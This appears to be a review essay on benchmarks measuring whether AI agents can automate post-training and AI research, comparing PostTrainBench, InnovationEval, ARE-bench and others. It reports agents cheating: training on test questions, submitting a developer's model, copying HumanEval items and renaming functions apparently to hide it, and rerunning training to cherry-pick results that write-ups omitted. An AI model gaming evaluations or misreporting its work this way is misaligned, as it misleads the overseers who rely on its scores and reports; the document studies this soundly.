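*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training. The agent receives a base model, a benchmark on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It gets no training data, starting code or settings. Four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, each paired with seven benchmarks, make 28 tasks. The agent may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring program or submit a different model. A language model checks each run, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score.

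In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of small Python problems. The base model solved none of the 20 problems it tried. The agent looked for public coding examples, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test, and started training the model on about 203,000 of them. The job timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished training, and then had to find a missing file before the model would load. The model scored 28.7%. A last round of training with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, for $4.62 in model fees.

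In PostTrainBench, the agents chose their own data and method, which PaperBench hardly requires. Nearly all of them chose supervised fine-tuning. Only those running Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and always after fine-tuning. The agents spent the rest of their effort on data and settings.

### 23.2% against 51.1%

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code software, averaged 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the four models averaged 51.1%, and the untrained base models 7.5%. The average gives each benchmark the weight

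w = 1 / (d − b),

where d is the developers' score and b the base model's. With these weights, every benchmark counts equally towards the share of the developers' improvement that an agent achieves. For Opus 4.6 that share is (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or 36%.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model shown examples | Opus 4.6's models | Developers' models | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
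| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
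| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% |

Much of the agent's gain comes from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Guessing scores 25% on GPQA, so the base models, which scored 8.5%, must have given many unusable answers. The models Opus 4.6 trained did no better than guessing. The third column shows the base models' scores when their input included a few worked examples. Excluding BFCL, these untrained models achieved 28% of the developers' improvement on average, slightly more than the 27% achieved by the models Opus 4.6 trained.

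Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, since that requires only correct formatting and instruction-following. Matching the developers would probably take reinforcement learning, learning from a stronger model, or new methods. Agents were improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 scored more than twice that about six months later.

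### Beating the developers on one benchmark

In three cases an agent's model beat the developer's:

- GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's version.
- An agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on BFCL, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version.
- An agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 33% on GPQA, compared with 31% for Google's version.

The GPQA result could be due to chance. The test has 448 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and this was the best of many runs. The BFCL wins are much larger, but Google and Hugging Face had to train assistants for many uses, while the agent could train for one skill at the expense of all others.

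The 89% is also open to some doubt. The public copy of BFCL includes a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions. In 12 BFCL runs, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on them with three of the four base models. A run that did this should have received the untrained model's score, so the 89% presumably passed the check, but it would be more convincing from an agent with no record of training on test questions.

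Other agents broke the rules more deliberately. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all of GPQA and repeated it ten times so that the model it was training would memorise it. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a usable model and submitted the developer's version instead. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training data and, in one case, added a suffix to the function names, apparently to hide the copying. The checks flagged Opus 4.6 12 times in 84 runs, more than any other agent.

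Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for this is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no violations. An agent caught cheating also receives a very low score for that run, so its measured ability depends partly on whether it cheats.

### Newer scores from one base model

*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores for Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. Its system uses several copies of Kimi K3. Some run experiments, others compare the results, and a main agent decides which directions to continue. Qwen3-4B averaged 54.5% over the seven benchmarks when this system trained it, and 43.7% when Kimi K3 trained it in Claude Code. Alibaba's own post-trained model scored 66.5%.

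These figures aren't comparable with the 23.2% because they are plain averages for one model. The scoring conditions must also have differed, since the untrained model already got 64% on BFCL. RSI-Master beat the developer only on BFCL, by 64.5% to 63.0%, but the untrained model had also beaten the developer there. Du and colleagues tested their own system and report that none of its experiments broke the rules.

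The 11-point gap between the two ways of running Kimi K3 is still informative, because it came from organising the search better without changing the model. According to Du and colleagues, an agent working alone often picks a training strategy early and spends the rest of its time adjusting it.

### InnovationEval and one missing invention

Epoch AI's InnovationEval also tests post-training, but it compares the agent's result with one from a research paper. Its only task so far, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), is to invent a post-training method that beats a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compares the gain over that method with the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agent has no access to the SDPO paper or the internet, and it has 3,000 GPU-hours, 300 times the allowance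 in PostTrainBench.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training and excluding gains made by improper means. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying methods the agent already had. Claude Fable 5 achieved none of SDPO's gain.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above a typical run, even though the training method has not improved. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

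The training data for newer models probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without attribution, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after some poor results. Neither matched the paper, so implementing a known idea was also difficult.

InnovationEval is closer to real post-training research than PaperBench, but it covers only one invention, which was chosen because it had succeeded. Many human teams with the same budget would also fail to match that invention. Giving several human teams the same 3,000 GPU-hours would show how far the agents are behind ordinary researchers.

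### ARE-bench: joining a project halfway

Most research requests come in the middle of a project. For *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) recruited researchers, collected records of their work with agents, and turned 75 of their requests into tasks. The agent receives the request, a summary of about ten earlier instructions that still apply, and the project's files as they were when the request was made, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. It passes only if it satisfies every item on a hidden checklist, which averages almost 16 items.

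In one task the agent has to repair a training program. Two repairs got the training running again, but one satisfied all 20 items and the other only 16. The second repair changed how the program handled coordinates and calculated the loss, contrary to a paper in the project folder, so the program no longer tested the same method.

GPT-6.1 Sol passed 66.2% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.9%, while the other five models stayed below 40%. Kimi K3 and two other models each passed about 69% when Lin and colleagues checked only the current request and general good practice. When they also checked requirements from earlier in the project, Kimi K3 passed 28.4% and the best of the three passed 40.0%. Part of the drop is automatic, because adding any requirement lowers an all-or-nothing score. But the three models, which had seemed equal on the simpler test, now differed by up to 11.6 points.

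ARE-bench covers work that tests built from papers leave out, especially continuing someone else's program, but the human still sets the project's direction. Lin and colleagues kept only sessions whose outcome they could check from the record, which probably excludes many decisions about what to try next.

### Tests inside the companies

Developers can write tests from problems that nobody outside the company has seen, so a model can't have memorised the answers. OpenAI's internal test of research debugging is one example. OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish delegated work without help, which is even closer to frontier work because the tasks are real. According to Rank and colleagues, Anthropic found in its 2025 evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sped up certain tasks but didn't yet automate an entry-level researcher's work.

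In all these tests, the company that sells the model also grades it. Companies also publish figures that are easy to mistake for results. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, reports that internal coding agents' share of research compute grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI adds that such figures do not measure research progress.

A model can be hard to measure even when an outside evaluator has access to it. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, though it concluded that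 Sol does not make fully automated AI research possible.

### An argument from history

The history of frontier training suggests a reason to distrust scores on paper-style tasks:

1. Frontier gains now come largely from data, infrastructure and post-training.
2. Paper-style tasks sample little of that work.
3. Skill at paper-style tasks predicts skill at frontier work poorly.
4. Scores on paper-style tasks are therefore weak evidence about how far AI can automate frontier development.

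The claim about gains fits OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 best. It is less certain for 2026, because outsiders don't know how much a better network contributed to the fall in the company's pretraining loss.

However, the argument rests only on the weaker claim that frontier gains come from work unlike the tasks in the test, so it would hold even if architecture research had not declined. Even if new architectures produced half of all frontier gains, PaperBench would still miss most of the work behind them, because its small experiments don't include new basic designs for language models.

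### How much of the work do the tests cover?

PaperBench covers few kinds of frontier work, but one of them is writing code, the largest use of agents at OpenAI. Whether its tasks sample "little" of that work therefore depends on how much weight one gives a common activity compared with a rare but decisive one.

The origin of a task is also a poor guide to what it covers. InnovationEval comes from a paper but requires an agent to plan a post-training project, while PostTrainBench comes from a developer's job but uses one GPU. Wu et al. (2026), in *InnovatorBench*, set 20 tasks in areas such as data, loss functions and reward design, and found agents impatient and bad at managing resources. It is more useful to ask what people have already decided before the agent starts:

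| Test | Already decided | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | The question and the method | Choosing either |
| RE-Bench | The goal, the score and a first solution | Work in a large shared codebase |
| PostTrainBench | The base model and one target | Training a model for many uses at once |
| InnovationEval | The stage of training and the method to beat | Every other kind of invention |
| ARE-bench | The direction of the project | Choosing or abandoning a direction |

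None of these tests approaches frontier scale, mainly because of the cost. OpenRSI, a research community that works with several universities, has published a preview of much larger tasks. One task, improving reinforcement learning for a 122-billion-parameter model, uses 20,864 H100-hours per run, which would cost about $42,000 at $2 an hour. Rank and colleagues ran 28 tasks three times each for their main agents. Doing the same with tasks of this size would cost about $3.5 million per agent.

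### Does one skill predict the other?

The argument depends most on this claim, and nobody has tested it directly. A proper test would score a dozen or more models on both paper-style tasks and real work inside a frontier developer, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. OpenAI and Anthropic have the necessary records for their own models, but neither has published such a comparison.

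One comparison gives weaker support than it appears to, because the two benchmarks are scored differently. According to Lin and colleagues, Alibaba reports that Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0% on PaperBench Code-Dev, the version that checks only the code. The same model passed fewer than 40% of the tasks in ARE-bench. PaperBench gives partial credit, while ARE-bench requires every item to be right. At 15.6 items per task, a model that satisfied each item 93% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 32% of the tasks (0.93^15.6). The difference in scoring could therefore account for the entire gap.

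Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from its work. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, so high benchmark scores don't guarantee satisfactory work. Those two might still have done better than the other four, in which case the index would predict the order of the models correctly but be a poor guide to their absolute level.

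A paper-style test might work in the same way. If a model that does well at replicating papers also tends to do well inside a laboratory, the scores are useful for comparing models. But even when the correlation is high, the scores can be poor evidence of whether AI can run a laboratory, because that depends on its absolute level of ability.

Repeated failure on a paper-style test is also strong evidence that a model can't fully automate frontier development, because frontier researchers have to write working experiments. Success is only mild evidence that it can. Suppose 95% of models with this ability would score above 90% on such a test, and so would 40% of models without it. A score above 90% would then multiply the odds that a model has the ability by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while a lower score would divide the odds by 0.60/0.05, or 12.

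However, a low score can be unfair to a model, because scores also depend on the agent software it runs in. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% on PostTrainBench in OpenAI's agent software but 7.7% in an open-source alternative, barely above the models' score before post-training. Anyone who saw only the second score would have judged the model almost useless at post-training.

### If coding skill transfers

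Critics can reply that both kinds of work use the same programming ability, so an agent that can turn a paper into code should also be able to handle a data filter or a training script. Most of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected that agents able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly speed up AI research.

Later results are partly consistent with this. *Beyond Final Scores* tested seven models on 36 tasks, from training models to writing low-level GPU programs. All seven scored between 0.88 and 0.97 out of 1 on its measure of whether agents deliver changes that run correctly. The GPU programs were the hardest, but scores on them still averaged 0.85.

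If coding skill transfers this well, anyone who dismisses paper-based scores will underestimate progress. The scores may also be too low, since the agents work under short time limits and often stop early. But a test that always starts from an empty folder would overstate what such agents can do in a company's existing codebase. ARE-bench's faulty repair ran without errors, and OpenAI's agents finished without help only a quarter of their tasks in serving code.

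### If engineering comes first

Agents may automate engineering long before they can judge what is worth doing. *Beyond Final Scores* describes them as "engineering optimizers", and its reviewers considered only three of 252 solutions new. But each task started from a working but deliberately poor program that agents could improve with well-known techniques, so they had little reason to invent anything. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues are better evidence, because the agents needed a new idea and did not find one.

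*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the same experiment, uses Amdahl's law to explain why this matters. If agents make a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

With p at 80% and s at 100, research goes only 4.8 times as fast, because people still do the remaining 20% at the old speed. With p at 95%, it goes 16.8 times as fast. Owen's interviewees said that planning takes little of their time, which suggests a high p, but they also have to wait for training runs, which faster programming does not shorten.

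A paper-based score that mostly rewards engineering would therefore overstate progress towards automated research as a whole. Tests like the shadow evaluations can understate it, because an agent that gets no credit for an unoriginal paper may still have done several weeks of engineering. A laboratory whose own staff supply the ideas would benefit from that work immediately.

### If architecture research is back

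DeepSeek and Moonshot changed their networks substantially between 2024 and 2026, so tests of architecture research may be more relevant than the argument from history implies. Researchers can describe a new attention layer in equations, run a small trial and compare the loss, much like the experiments in a published paper. If agents are good at such trials, a benchmark without them would understate how much frontier work AI can do.

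Some improvements, like HybridNorm, succeed in a small trial but fail in a larger model, so an agent could score well on a benchmark of small trials and contribute nothing to a frontier model. A better test would have the agent choose one of its ideas for a larger run and score the agent on the result.

### Every test goes out of date

A benchmark matched to the work of 2026 will also become outdated. InnovationEval was outdated before Epoch AI published it, because newer models had apparently been trained on the answer, and memorised answers inflate scores. Rank and colleagues plan to replace the base models and benchmarks in PostTrainBench as agents improve, which keeps the test difficult but makes scores from different years harder to compare.

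The work also changes as staff hand over to agents the tasks that agents do well. A test that keeps the 2026 mixture of tasks will then overstate how much of the remaining human work AI can do. It could also understate progress if developers find a way to avoid a task that agents fail at. For example, agents' weakness at building training environments would matter much less if a new training method needed fewer environments.

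ARE-bench's procedure offers a partial solution, since its builders could collect new sessions every year and take tasks from researchers' current work. A frontier developer could do the same with its own records. It would need to keep some old tasks in each new edition to tell whether a different score came from changes in the agents or in the work being tested.
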